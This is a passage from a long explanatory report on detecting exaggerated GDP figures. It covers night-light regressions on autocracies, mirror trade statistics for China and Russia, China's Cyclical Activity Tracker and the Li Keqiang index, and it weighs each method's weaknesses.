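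In years when a country's lights are weak by both its own standards and the world's, the gradient is 80% larger than in other years (p = 0.067). A government has more to gain from exaggerating in those years, and less risk of getting caught. Overstating growth by 20% adds two percentage points if the economy grew by 10%, but only 0.2 points if it grew by 1%.

Many autocracies hold elections, though incumbents rarely lose them. The evidence that autocracies overstate growth more before a vote is mixed. Martinez looks at the year before an election because GDP figures come out with a delay, so voters will probably see that year's growth before they choose. Across the whole scale, the gradient is 20% larger in those years, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.121). Among "not free" countries alone, the excess elasticity rises by more than half, which is statistically significant.

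Foreign aid provides a more striking test. The draft follows 82 poor countries that initially qualified for aid from the World Bank's International Development Association, 27 of which crossed its income threshold during the period. The autocracy gradient appears only after countries cross the threshold, as one would expect if governments stop worrying about looking too rich for aid and start wanting to look successful. The jump gets larger when Martinez accounts for the higher incomes of countries above the threshold by letting the elasticity vary with income.

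The threshold applies to official income, so a government that starts to exaggerate is more likely to cross it. That would change the explanation of the motive, but the government would still be exaggerating. Exaggeration also matters for research on whether aid works, because if governments begin to inflate growth just as their aid falls, official figures will hide some of the damage from losing it. In a December 2021 draft, Martinez reports that correcting GDP changes the estimated effect of aid on income.

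The aid test does not show that poor autocracies hide growth. If they did, their elasticity would be lower than that of democracies also below the threshold, and Martinez finds no difference. But those democracies have the same reason to look poor, and the comparison would not detect hidden growth if both groups left out the same share. An average over dozens of autocracies could also conceal one state that was hiding a boom, especially if others were exaggerating their growth.

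The draft also splits GDP by type of spending. The gradient appears in investment and government expenditure, but not in household consumption, exports or imports. Governments supply much of the data on investment and their own spending. Statisticians estimate household consumption largely from surveys, and a country's exports have to roughly match what its trading partners report buying. If officials raised the final total and spread the increase evenly across the components, all five should show a gradient. Martinez therefore thinks the exaggeration enters earlier, through the data that feed into the accounts.

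Later revisions do not remove the gradient. He compares editions of the World Bank's data published between 2005 and 2017, all for the years 1992 to 2003, and finds about the same gradient in each. Waiting for revised figures may therefore not help outsiders. Countries that sign up to the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a voluntary set of rules on publishing economic statistics, show no gradient. Most of this is probably because honest governments are more willing to sign. The excess elasticity did fall in "not free" countries after they joined, but only six such countries did.

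### Other explanations for a steeper slope

**Industrial structure.** If autocracies rely more on industries that add little light, such as farming, they could grow a lot without brightening much. Martinez lets the elasticity vary with the shares of agriculture, industry, manufacturing and services in GDP, and with income from oil and other natural resources. The elasticity falls as agriculture's share rises, but the autocracy gradient barely changes. The gradient also doesn't depend on how GDP divides between consumption, investment, government spending and trade. The data for that test cover fewer countries, and the gradient there implies an overstatement of 21% in the least free countries (p = 0.079). These results seem to answer the objection fairly well, though broad sectors can hide differences between industries, since "services" includes both street markets and software.

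**Electrification.** A government that connects villages to the grid can add a lot of light with little extra output, and regimes may differ in how eagerly they do this. The gradient remains when the elasticity is allowed to vary with urban and rural access to electricity, or with the share of people who live in cities. These tests do not cover how long lamps stay on or how bright they are, which may also differ between regimes.

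Weak statistical offices could explain some of the apparent overstatement, because autocracies are often poor and poor countries often have unreliable accounts. In a sample of 117 developing countries with World Bank ratings for statistical quality, the gradient is smaller and implies an overstatement of 18% in the least free countries (p = 0.073). Controlling for the ratings makes little further difference. Martinez adds that it isn't obvious why officials who were only guessing would keep guessing too high.

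Autocracies might overstate their growth partly because they are getting better at counting. When a statistical office starts to include businesses that it used to miss, old activity can show up as new growth. In *Blinded by the Light?*, Roger looks at Botswana, Ethiopia, Ghana, Niger and Nigeria, which had each overhauled their accounts after a gap of at least ten years. They reported average growth of 7.5% a year between 2003 and 2013, while Roger's estimate from lights is 5.4%. That gap could arise without anyone lying. The example shows that honest errors can all go in the same direction, but not that better counting explains the difference between regimes, since Botswana and Ghana were democracies. A World Bank rating from a single year will not pick up improvements that came later.

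The growth that accompanies a given increase in light (the elasticity) may vary so much between countries, for reasons unrelated to politics, that comparing autocracies with democracies is misleading. Roger compares Poland and Thailand, whose accounts economists generally trust and whose economies grew by about the same amount between 1992 and 2013. Poland's light became 2.5 times as bright and Thailand's almost five times. Poland therefore had about 1.7 times as much growth for the same proportional increase in light, before any allowance for worldwide trends. That difference of about 70% is twice the 35% that Martinez attributes to autocracy.

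Giving each country its own elasticity can remove the exaggeration along with differences that have nothing to do with manipulation. Suppose a regime always multiplies its growth by 1.35. Its estimated elasticity will then be 1.35 times too high, and predictions based on it will match the inflated figures. Roger avoids this by estimating each country's elasticity and then predicting what it should be from characteristics such as location and economic structure. This method closes a substantial part of the gap between official and satellite growth. Corrections that use the same elasticity for every country are as large for countries with the best data as for those with the worst, which suggests that many of them are spurious.

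Martinez instead gives each country its own elasticity and checks whether it changes when the political system does. Using this method in the 2018 draft, he estimates that countries that become as autocratic as the scale allows overstate growth by 22% relative to the freest ones (p = 0.085), a little over half the estimate without separate elasticities. When a country becomes "not free" and stays so for at least six years, its elasticity takes five years to become clearly different from that of free countries. In countries that leave the category, the difference fades within about three years. Permanent features of a country, such as its latitude, can't explain these changes, but reforms that arrive with a new regime could.

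Comparing regions within one country avoids some of these problems. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares Chinese prefectures' reported GDP with a prediction based on their lights and on national GDP. Between 2011 and 2019, the reports were about 2.3 percentage points too high on average. This estimate covers only local exaggeration relative to the national figure, so any exaggeration in the national figure would be additional.

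**Errors in the satellite data.** In the draft, Martinez checks several faults in DMSP images. He includes the constant for each year that *Lost in Translation?* criticises, but also lets the elasticity vary by year, latitude, region and the number of dark or saturated cells. The gradient remains in all of these checks.

Random noise is harder to deal with. As in Henderson and colleagues' estimates, noise in the lights flattens the slope, and it flattens it less where true growth varies more. Autocracies plausibly have more booms and collapses than democracies, so their slope would be flattened less. Suppose light and true output grow one for one, but true growth accounts for 27% of the variation in recorded light in democracies and 36% in autocracies, with noise making up the rest. Even if every government told the truth, the slopes would be 0.27 and 0.36, and an economist would find that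 autocracies overstated their growth by 33%.

*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) gives this worry a formal basis by proving that a measured elasticity combines the underlying elasticity, flattening caused by noise, and an effect that depends on an area's size and how unevenly activity is spread within it. Martinez's draft tests for the third component by letting the elasticity vary with a country's area and how unequally its light is distributed, and the gradient remains. It has no equally direct test for the flattening.

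The paper's other results suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Noise should matter less over long periods, yet between 1992–93 and 2005–06 the implied overstatement for the least free countries is larger, at about 40%. Noise in the lights also does not easily explain why the gradient appears in government spending but not in household consumption, or why it appears when a country becomes too rich for aid. Manipulation is the simplest explanation that fits all these patterns. Noise could still account for part of the 35%, and no one has a good estimate of how much.

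### Additions, multipliers and votes

An earlier study, *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (Magee and Doces, 2015), measured exaggeration in percentage points rather than as a share of growth. It found that dictatorships report growth 0.5 to 1.5 points a year higher than their night lights suggest. Martinez's estimate of 35% is similar at ordinary growth rates, since it adds 1.4 points to true growth of 4%. The two estimates differ more in a boom, when 35% adds 3.5 points to true growth of 10%.

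These estimates agree more closely in size than in the evidence behind them. When Martinez adds the autocracy score to the lights regression without letting the slope vary, he finds that autocracies report less growth than their lights suggest, the opposite of Magee and Doces' result. He attributes this to the set-up, because they compare growth rates between countries, while his country constants compare each country with itself over time. In his model, the coefficient on the autocracy score mixes exaggeration with real differences in growth that lights capture better under one kind of regime than another, so it could be positive or negative whether or not anyone had lied. He therefore looks at how the slope varies with the autocracy score.

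Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, keep the simple difference between reported and predicted growth, but estimate a separate relationship between lights and growth for each of 132 countries. They compare this difference with ratings of political institutions from 1992 to 2008. For the same change in lights, countries with the highest rating for democratic accountability report 1.9 points less growth than those with the lowest. The gap is 2.1 points when the relationship is the same for all countries, so letting it vary changes the result little.

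The link with democracy is fragile, however. Once the regression also includes corruption, bureaucratic quality, the rule of law and government stability, the effect of accountability falls to about 0.1 points and could easily be zero. The most corrupt countries still report 2.6 points more growth than the least corrupt, but that gap may not reflect misreporting. Corrupt countries tend to be poor, and some poor countries really do grow fast as they catch up. The regression has no country constants, so it would count real growth that lights persistently miss as exaggeration.

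Chan and colleagues also argue that democracies misreport growth and gain support by doing so. In democracies, each extra point of reported growth that night lights do not explain is followed, on average, by about half a point more support for the governing party in the next year's surveys. They find no such pattern in autocracies. But voters may be rewarding real growth that doesn't show up in night lights, such as higher pay in offices that were already lit, which would win votes for an honest government too. The survey result also rests on only 89 observations. If Chan and colleagues are nonetheless right, autocracies exaggerate by more than Martinez's 35%, since his estimate assumes that democracies report honestly.

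### Replications and newer satellites

The reproduction described in *Martinez (2022)* translated the published code into another programming language and ran it on the original data. The resulting coefficient was 0.0216, compared with the published 0.022. This confirms that the data and code produce the main number, but it doesn't show whether governments were lying or the lights were misleading.

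Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it appears. Martinez's 2018 draft and Chan and colleagues both use Henderson and colleagues' lights data for the same years, so an error in those data could affect both. The published version of Martinez's paper covers later years, but it still stops in 2013 and uses data from the older DMSP satellites.

A more independent test would use the newer VIIRS data. If noise in the DMSP images explains much of the gradient, the gradient should shrink when the measurements improve. With Chiovelli and colleagues' combined series, the regression could cover three decades and show whether the gradient holds after 2013, when many countries became less free.

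But simply adding the newer years could produce a misleading autocracy gradient. LEDs and energy saving have dimmed several rich democracies, including France. If their economies grow while their lights dim, the link between light and GDP will weaken among democracies, and autocracies will look more dishonest by comparison even if their statistics have not changed. A convincing re-estimate would need data on when each country replaced its street lamps.

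## What can trading partners' records reveal?

Trading partners' customs records track an economy's quarterly changes much more precisely than night lights do, and the government under suspicion doesn't keep them. They can expose false trade figures and show whether an economy is speeding up or slowing down. They are much less useful for detecting whether a government overstates growth by the same amount every year, and they capture services poorly.

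When one country ships goods to another, the exporter's customs office should record the shipment leaving and the importer's should record it arriving. Economists call the partners' records of a country's trade "mirror statistics". If a government invents exports or leaves out imports, its figures should stop matching its partners'.

### Why honest records disagree

Two countries' customs offices rarely report the same value for the same goods, even when both are honest. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of a shipment, while exporting countries leave them out. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessing China's Merchandise Trade Data Using Mirror Statistics* (2015) assumes that freight and insurance make up 5% of import values, though an older IMF estimate was 10%. At 5%, goods recorded as $100 million of exports would be recorded as about $105 million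 of imports.

Goods that travel through a third place cause larger differences. About 12% of China's trade in 2014 passed through Hong Kong on its way elsewhere. If Chinese shoes go to Australia through Hong Kong, China may record an export to Hong Kong while Australia records an import from China. A trader in Hong Kong may also have raised the price. Economists can correct for this because Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by origin and destination. Singapore does not publish this breakdown, and goods that only change ships in a port may never clear customs there.

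Shipping time can also make two countries' records differ. Iron ore takes about two weeks to get from Western Australia to northern China, so a cargo that leaves in late December appears in different years in the two countries' statistics. Customs offices may also put the same product in different categories, or disagree about which territories belong to a country. According to the think tank Bruegel's *Global trade tracker*, such differences, together with fraud, typically make reported imports higher than the exports that partners report.

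American and Chinese officials worked through these reasons together in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Second Phase Report on the Statistical Discrepancy of Merchandise Trade* (2012). For 2010, the United States recorded $81.65 billion more in imports from China than China recorded in exports to the United States. The table applies their corrections one at a time.

| Correction (2010, billions of US dollars) | US record | Chinese record | Gap |
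|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 364.94 | 283.29 | 81.65 |
| Remove imports by Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, which China counts separately | 364.17 | 283.29 | 80.88 |
| Remove mark-ups by middlemen on goods shipped directly | 342.06 | 283.29 | 58.77 |
| Correct for goods sent through Hong Kong | 321.59 | 283.29 | 38.30 |
| Correct for goods sent through other places | 304.11 | 283.29 | 20.82 |
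| Adjust for goods still at sea when the year ended | 307.16 | 283.29 | 23.87 |
| Remove foreign goods that China re-exported | 307.16 | 279.87 | 27.29 |

These corrections remove two thirds of the gap, leaving a gap equal to about 7.5% of the imports that the United States recorded. Only this remainder would be worth investigating, and even it could have an innocent cause. But some of the corrected amount may also reflect misreporting, because the officials had to estimate the $22 billion in mark-ups, and a Chinese exporter that understated its prices to keep profits abroad would produce much the same pattern.

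The table has no line for freight because the United States tracks shipping charges on its imports separately. Freight does matter for trade in the other direction. China recorded $10.22 billion more in imports from the United States than the United States recorded in exports to China. Removing an estimated $5.05 billion in freight and insurance roughly halves the gap. But the American figure also included $6.13 billion of re-exported foreign goods and some smaller items that China did not count. When officials removed these too, the gap rose to $12.08 billion, larger than the original. Two records can therefore look close because their differences partly cancel out.

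### Invented exports and missing imports

The Reserve Bank of Australia made similar corrections when it compared China's trade figures with those of more than 40 partners, which accounted for over 70% of China's trade in 2014. For most of the previous decade, the two sets of figures grew at similar rates. But from 2012, China reported higher exports than its partners' records implied, and its reported exports grew more erratically. Most of the difference came from exports to Hong Kong. When the bank replaced China's record of those exports with Hong Kong's, the totals matched much better.

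Fake invoices were at least part of the cause. China restricted speculative money coming into the country, but it let exporters freely exchange the dollars they earned for renminbi. A company that overstated its exports could bring in extra dollars and convert them. This was profitable because renminbi paid more interest than dollars and investors expected the renminbi to rise. The authorities tightened their checks on trade documents in 2013. By early 2014, expectations for the renminbi had begun to turn, and companies had a reason to overstate imports instead, because paying for goods that didn't exist moved money out of the country.

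Companies invented these exports and the government tried to stop the practice, so a gap in mirror statistics is not evidence that a government has lied. The gap may not affect GDP much either. The bank notes that China's statisticians calculate GDP mainly from production, so trade figures do not directly determine it.

To tell fraud from ordinary error, economists can check whether the gap is larger where someone has more to gain. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, did this with goods that China imported from Hong Kong in 1998. For each of 1,663 products, they compared the exports that Hong Kong recorded with the imports that China recorded, and related the difference to China's tax on the product (the tariff plus value-added tax):

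log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China) = α + β × tax rate + error

They estimated β at 2.93, so each additional percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3%.

The average gap would have been misleading because it was negative: China tended to record more imports than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports. Chinese customs apparently counted some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong's own. But importers paid the same tax on a product either way, so this confusion should not have been worse for heavily taxed products. The link between the gap and the tax rate is therefore better evidence of evasion than the size of the gap.

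Much of the evasion consisted of mislabeling goods. A product's gap was wider when similar products carried lower taxes, as we would expect if importers were declaring it as one of those products. In 1996, for example, tax rates within narrow groups of furniture differed by 20 points on average, and the gap was 64% larger for the items with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and the difference in gaps fell to about 3%. As another check, where all imports of a product were exempt from tariffs, the estimated effect of the tax rate on the gap was around zero.

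After allowing for mislabelling, Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers had understated the total quantity of goods. Most of the missing imports were in China's records as other products or at a lower price. A country that wanted to hide purchases of machinery or computer chips could likewise record them as less notable goods, and its import total would still look normal. The partner's records might have the right label, but only a product-by-product comparison would reveal the mismatch.

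Importers can also evade tariffs by routing goods through a third place. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, found that the higher China's tariff on a product, the larger the share of it that reached China through Hong Kong, although this route brought no legal tax advantage. An economist who treats all rerouted trade as innocent may therefore discard some evidence of evasion.

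### From trade to growth

Imports are also a proxy for the whole economy, since factories that produce more need more foreign parts and richer households buy more foreign goods. *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2019) tested this on 165 countries from 1990 to 2014. In countries with the best statistics, the correlation between import growth and GDP growth averaged nearly 0.8, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step. In countries with the worst statistics, it was 0.36. The obvious explanation is that bad statistics make GDP figures less accurate, although poor countries' economies may also differ in ways that weaken the link. China had the lowest rating for its statistics but a correlation of about 0.6.

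The researchers, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, then used imports to find out which Chinese statistics were reliable. Their method has five steps.

1. They add up what the rest of the world reports exporting to China and Hong Kong, leave out trade between the two, and adjust for prices. This is the benchmark, and no Chinese agency has any control over it.
2. They collect 14 Chinese indicators, including GDP, electricity and retail sales, and calculate each one's growth over the previous four quarters.
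3. They subtract each series' own slow-moving trend and rescale the result so that its standard deviation, a measure of its typical swing, is 1.
4. They combine the indicators in every possible way, which gives 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 combinations. Each combination becomes a single index, a weighted average that captures as much as possible of the movement its indicators share. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.)
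5. They test how well each index predicts the benchmark, allowing for changes in the exchange rate. They fit the relationship on data up to 2015 and test it again on 2016 to 2018.

The score averages the typical prediction errors in the two periods, so lower is better. GDP alone scores 0.85, worse than electricity alone at 0.68. The Li Keqiang index, which combines electricity, rail freight and bank lending, scores 0.61, and all 14 indicators together score 0.56. The paper's preferred combination, called the China Cyclical Activity Tracker, scores 0.50. Its eight indicators are electricity, exports, industrial production, consumer expectations, investment in fixed assets, new floor space, retail sales and rail freight. It excludes GDP, and adding GDP to the other 13 indicators makes the predictions slightly worse.

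The tracker's score somewhat overstates its accuracy. The tracker was chosen partly because it did well in 2016 to 2018, so those years were not a true test of a finished index. With thousands of possible combinations of indicators, some will fit well by luck. The preferred index in an earlier version of the study, *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2015), had only four indicators, one of which, the supply of raw materials, is not among the later eight. But the exact list matters little. The index of all 14 indicators involves no such selection, and it moves closely with the tracker.

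The reliability of official GDP figures varied a great deal over time. Before 2008, official growth was only weakly related to the imports that trading partners reported. From 2008 to 2013, the two moved closely together. After that, official growth became implausibly smooth and stayed close to a gently falling trend. Imports and the tracker still fluctuated about as much as they had before the financial crisis, with a clear slowdown in 2015 and a strong recovery by early 2017.

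This smoothness could hide booms as well as slumps, because if officials pull each year's figure towards a target, they understate growth in good years and overstate it in bad ones. China's official figures may have missed some growth around early 2017, even if they exaggerated growth over the decade. Fernald and colleagues can't tell whether the smoothness was deliberate. They also can't tell whether the poor match before 2008 was deliberate, since it could reflect surveys that covered too little of the economy.

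By mid-2019, the tracker had fallen back to slightly below its trend and matched official GDP again. It also supported the official account of the pandemic. China reported that its GDP was 6.8% lower in the first quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, but 4.8% higher by the third quarter, and some observers doubted so fast a recovery. *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT* (Beauregard, Fernald and Spiegel, 2020) found that the tracker fell to 4.0 standard deviations below trend and then returned almost exactly to trend. Official GDP fell further, to 6.4 standard deviations below. A government trying to hide the slump would probably not have published a figure worse than its other indicators implied.

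### Why a constant exaggeration disappears

The tracker measures growth relative to trend, so it can't detect a government that adds the same amount to its growth figure every year. If true growth is g, its trend is τ, and the government always adds b percentage points, then reported growth is g + b and its trend is τ + b. The deviation from trend is (g + b) − (τ + b) = g − τ, the same as it would be if the government reported honestly.

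For example, if an economy grows by 4%, 5% and 6% and its government reports 6%, 7% and 8%, the deviations from the mean are −1, 0 and +1 in both cases. Multiplying growth by a constant doesn't show up either. An autocracy that overstated those rates by 35%, Martinez's average, would report 5.4%, 6.75% and 8.1%. The deviations and their standard deviation would both be 35% larger, and rescaling divides one by the other, so the result would be the same. Chen and colleagues' estimate that China's growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 points a year lower than reported is therefore compatible with the tracker.

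Beauregard and colleagues acknowledge that the index is better suited to measuring ups and downs than systematic bias. They nonetheless conclude that it "does not suggest any sizeable systematic bias" in China's figures. That is true, but it is weak evidence because the index would rarely reveal such a bias. Fernald and colleagues make a rough separate check by comparing trends. In mid-2019, the trend in GDP growth was 1.1 standard deviations below its long-run average, while the median for the eight indicators was 0.7 below. So the indicators gave no sign that China's long slowdown was worse than the government admitted. This comparison still can't detect an exaggeration that had been there from the start.

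A hidden boom would similarly become harder to detect over time. If an economy suddenly accelerated and bought more from abroad, its partners' exports to it would jump above trend while official GDP stayed flat, and the difference would be easy to see. But the trend adjusts over several years, so if the boom continued, fast growth would start to look normal.

The tracker has also become less independent. All eight indicators come from Chinese agencies, and foreign data were used only to select them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker* cautions that partners' figures are probably less informative after about 2018, because trade disputes may have distorted them. The tracker's reading for the last quarter of 2025, about half a standard deviation below trend, therefore relies on Chinese statistics that were validated against foreign records years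 ago. If officials had since started to manipulate several of these statistics together, the tracker would probably follow the false figures.

### When a country stops publishing

Partners' records are most valuable when a government publishes nothing. Russia's customs service stopped releasing trade statistics soon after the country invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its head said this would prevent "misleading estimates, speculation, and discrepancies", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Resumes Publication of Trade Statistics After Year-Long Pause* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought the government more likely wanted to hide economic damage and perhaps new import routes that foreigners could trace.

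Outsiders could still follow much of Russia's trade through its partners' records. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) gathers figures from 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade in 2019. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, used partners' data in the same way in *Russian export earnings start to decline, recovery in imports continues* (2022). It estimated that by August 2022 Russia's imports were about 30% below their level before the invasion, having fallen even further in the spring. Imports from the European Union had halved, imports from China had recovered, and imports from Turkey had doubled. Exports were about as high as before, helped by high oil prices and by sales to India that had grown five- or sixfold.

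Russia published its totals for 2022 the following March. Imports had fallen by 11.7% from the year before and exports had risen by almost 20%, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Daily Memo*. A yearly total can't confirm an estimate for August, but partners' records correctly showed the broad pattern, in which imports fell sharply and then partly recovered while exports held up.

Родичев and Зиняков (2026), two economists in Moscow, compare Russia's trade records with its partners' in *Динамика расхождений статистики внешней торговли РФ*. They divide the difference between the two records by their average, so 0 means perfect agreement and 2 means that only one side recorded any trade. For Russia's exports, weighted by the size of each product group, the result barely changed, from 0.076 in 2021 to 0.072 in 2022. For imports, it rose from 0.11 to 0.27. So partners' records were a good substitute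 for Russia's own export figures in the first year of the war, but a much poorer one for imports, including machinery and vehicles.

Russia's central bank still publishes monthly totals, and since the spring of 2022 the imports it reports have exceeded partners' recorded exports by a growing margin. Export figures also began to diverge in 2024. The central bank's numbers could be wrong, but partners also have reasons to leave trade out. KSE (2026), a Kyiv School of Economics tracker of sensitive exports to Russia, points out that countries under pressure to stop selling such goods have an incentive to obscure the sales, and concludes that relying on partners' data almost certainly leads to an undercount.

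Russia's own records have become less complete. *Covering their trail* (2025), an investigation by the Russian exile news outlet The Insider, found that about 180 categories of mostly high-tech goods had vanished from the customs database. Firms that specialised in importing microchips had disappeared from the import records rather than switching to declaring other products, yet their tax filings showed no sign that they were closing or shrinking. Russia's imports of sanctioned products for engineering, electronics and metal production came to $22 billion in 2024.

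Mirror statistics depend on the two sides having different motives. A Hong Kong exporter in 1998 had no reason to lie to Hong Kong's customs office to help a mainland importer avoid Chinese tariffs. But when a company sells restricted electronics to Russia through a third country, both the seller and the buyer have a reason to lie. If both hide the sale, their records can match, and comparing them won't reveal it.

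### Services

Software subscriptions and consultancy contracts do not pass through customs as goods do, so statisticians learn about trade in services mainly by asking companies what they sold abroad and to whom. Statisticians in the buyer's country ask different companies, and the answers often disagree even when nobody has a motive to lie. For example, the United States and the United Kingdom have both reported a surplus in their services trade with each other, which is impossible if they are measuring the same trade. One reason is that American statisticians count Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man together with the United Kingdom, while British statisticians leave them out.

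Some pairs of countries have hardly any trade records to compare. China's customs office reports $61 billion of goods exports to Russia and $74 billion of imports in the first half of 2026, both up by more than 20% on a year earlier. But BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) adds that there are no country-level figures for their total services trade, only partial evidence such as a rise in tourism.

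Imports of goods are also a weaker guide to an economy that grows through services. Fernald and colleagues found that US import growth between 1986 and 2016 had a correlation of 0.9 with growth in goods production, but only 0.5 with growth in services. A boom in software or finance could therefore add a lot to GDP without a matching rise in the goods that trading partners record.

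## What do electricity, freight and credit figures add, and can they be faked?

Trading partners' records cover only what crosses the border, so economists use a country's own figures for electricity, freight and bank lending to follow activity inside it month by month. These are harder to fake than GDP because someone pays for every unit. But they track factories better than services, and they usually come from the same state as the GDP figures they are meant to check.

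### A dinner in Beijing

On 12 March 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province, had dinner with the American ambassador. Li called GDP figures "man-made", according to the embassy's cable, which Scoop's *Cablegate* reproduces. He preferred to watch electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending, and said with a smile that all other figures were "for reference only". Liaoning had reported growth of 12.8% for 2006, while electricity consumption had risen by 10%. Li trusted the freight figures because the railway charges by weight, and the lending figures because banks charge interest.

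Marketplace (2010) reported the remarks that December, after WikiLeaks published the cable. According to The Economist's *How to measure China's true economic growth* (2023), the magazine combined the three indicators in 2010, partly for fun, to see what they showed about the whole country. The result became known as the Li Keqiang index.

The simplest version of the index averages the growth rates of the three series. Suppose that electricity use grows by 4%, rail freight falls by 10% and bank loans grow by 14%. The index then grows by (4 − 10 + 14) / 3, or about 2.7%. Analysts have to rescale the index to estimate GDP growth, because the three series don't normally grow at the same rate as GDP. They usually do this by comparing the index with official GDP over an earlier period.

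### Letting night lights choose the weights

Many analyses of the three indicators have suggested that China's growth is more volatile and significantly lower than the official figures show, according to Fortune's *The ABCs of PRC GDP* (2018). But these results depend on how much weight each indicator gets, and Li didn't give the ambassador any weights.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to choose them. Errors in the lights come from weather and changing satellites, while errors in official series come from misreporting and statistical methods. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, an indicator that moves with the lights probably does so because both follow real output. For 27 provinces and groups of provinces between 2004 and 2013, they estimated:

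ln(lights) = province constant + year constant + b₁ ln(electricity) + b₂ ln(rail freight) + b₃ ln(loans) + error

The year constants are essential because, for China as a whole, growth in lights was not correlated with official GDP growth, largely because the satellites kept changing. With these constants, the regression tests only whether the provinces that brightened faster than others also used more electricity, moved more freight or borrowed more.

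The estimates were 0.153 for electricity, 0.035 for freight and 0.275 for loans. Dividing each by their sum, 0.463, gives weights of 33%, 8% and 59%. With these weights, the invented growth rates above give index growth of 8.8% instead of 2.7%.

Something similar happened in 2015. Rail freight fell steeply and electricity growth weakened, but bank lending kept growing. To turn their index into a growth rate, Clark and colleagues estimated how it had related to official GDP between 2005 and 2012, then assumed that the relationship still held. The equal-weighted index implied growth of 6.3% for the last quarter of 2015, slightly below the official 6.6%. The new weights implied 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 9.2%. (All these rates are in logs.)

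That interval is too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about the weights but not about whether the relationship from 2005 to 2012 still held. Like the China Cyclical Activity Tracker, the method can't detect a constant exaggeration in official growth figures, which would carry over into the 8.2%. The estimate therefore supports the claim that growth had slowed less than officials reported more strongly than the claim that its true rate was above 6.6%.

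The result also depends on how the indicators enter the regression. When the researchers added provincial GDP to the three separate indicators, the estimate fell to 7.2%. When they combined GDP with the equal-weighted index, it fell to 5.9%, below the official figure. Their conclusion that China's economy had not collapsed is more convincing. One private index, from Lombard Street Research, had put growth at about 3% in the previous quarter.

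The large weight on loans may be misleading. If banks lend mainly for construction, and construction adds more light than other kinds of output, the regression will overstate the weight on loans. That weight persisted when the researchers controlled for the output of agriculture, industry and services. But China's statisticians count construction as part of industry, so these controls don't fully rule out the problem. Electricity has a more obvious problem, because it powers the lights being measured. Correcting for this lowers its weight, which makes the estimate depend even more on loans.

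Clark, Dawson and Pinkovskiy (2020), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, replaced loans with M2, a measure of money that consists mostly of cash and bank deposits. The Chinese authorities had alternately tightened and loosened "shadow" credit, which reaches borrowers outside ordinary bank loans, so total credit swung while bank lending stayed steady. M2 fluctuated more than bank lending but less than total credit. The researchers still took the weights from provincial data on loans because they had no equivalent data for M2.

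They also built a broader index with retail sales, new building, property investment, air passengers and exports, and averaged both with two statistical indices. The average suggests that growth fell by almost two percentage points between the end of 2013 and the end of 2015, about twice the official slowdown. It also suggests that growth recovered by just over one point by early 2017, while official growth barely moved. An economy can grow faster than its government reports and still slow down more sharply, so these findings are consistent with the 2017 paper's title.

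World commodity prices provide some support for this version. Between 2014 and 2018, the average index explained 43% of the monthly variation in those prices, while official Chinese GDP explained none. But heavy industry buys most of those commodities, so the comparison provides little information about services. The researchers warn against relying on Li's three indicators alone while China's economy and financial system are changing so fast.

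### When electricity and output part ways

In an article carried by MacroBusiness' *Is China rebalancing or just slowing?* (2014), Chen Long and Andrew Batson of the research firm Gavekal argued that people had "severely abused" the Li Keqiang index. They wrote that electricity growth mostly follows the metals industry and that the main cargo on China's railways is coal for power stations. Two of the index's three indicators, electricity and rail freight, therefore measure much the same thing. That was probably less of a problem in Liaoning, an old industrial province, than in the country as a whole.

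Services accounted for about 42% of China's GDP when Li met the ambassador and more than 50% by the end of 2015, according to Peter Cai of the Lowy Institute. He quotes the economist Nicholas Lardy as saying that growth in healthcare, education, entertainment and travel creates little or no demand for power or freight. Data centres are an exception. Li made the same point as Lardy in The Economist in November 2015 and said the government would pay more attention to jobs, incomes and the environment, according to CCPIT's *'New Keqiang index' highlights income level and environment* (2015). The shift to services was real, though Li, who was premier by then, also had a reason to play down weak industrial figures.

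Rising efficiency also weakens the link between electricity use and output. Growth in electricity use is roughly growth in output plus growth in the electricity needed per unit of output. If electricity use grows by 4% a year and the electricity needed per unit falls by 2%, output is growing by about 6%. The Economist points out that a steady fall does little harm, because economists can allow for the trend and look at departures from it. But if the fall speeds up to 3% a year and nobody notices, the estimate of output growth will be one percentage point too low.

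Electrification has the opposite effect, because a family that replaces a coal stove with an electric heater, or a petrol car with an electric one, uses more power without necessarily producing more. An economist who ignored this could mistake the switch to electricity for a hidden boom. *Assessing China's economic health beyond GDP*, by the data company Macrobond, shows the Li Keqiang index above official growth, but electrification or a burst of lending could produce that gap even if the official figure were correct.

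The pandemic disrupted the relationship more suddenly. Retail sales, air travel and the property market fell much further than industry, electricity use or rail freight, while M2 grew quickly. The Economist thinks this, rather than greater efficiency, made the index unreliable. A lockdown that shuts restaurants but leaves aluminium smelters running will look mild in the electricity data.

### The year the governor changes

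Comparing GDP with electricity figures can still reveal manipulation if researchers know when officials have the most reason to exaggerate. In Chinese provinces, one such time is a change of party secretary or governor, because the outgoing leader may want a promotion and the new one may want an impressive start.

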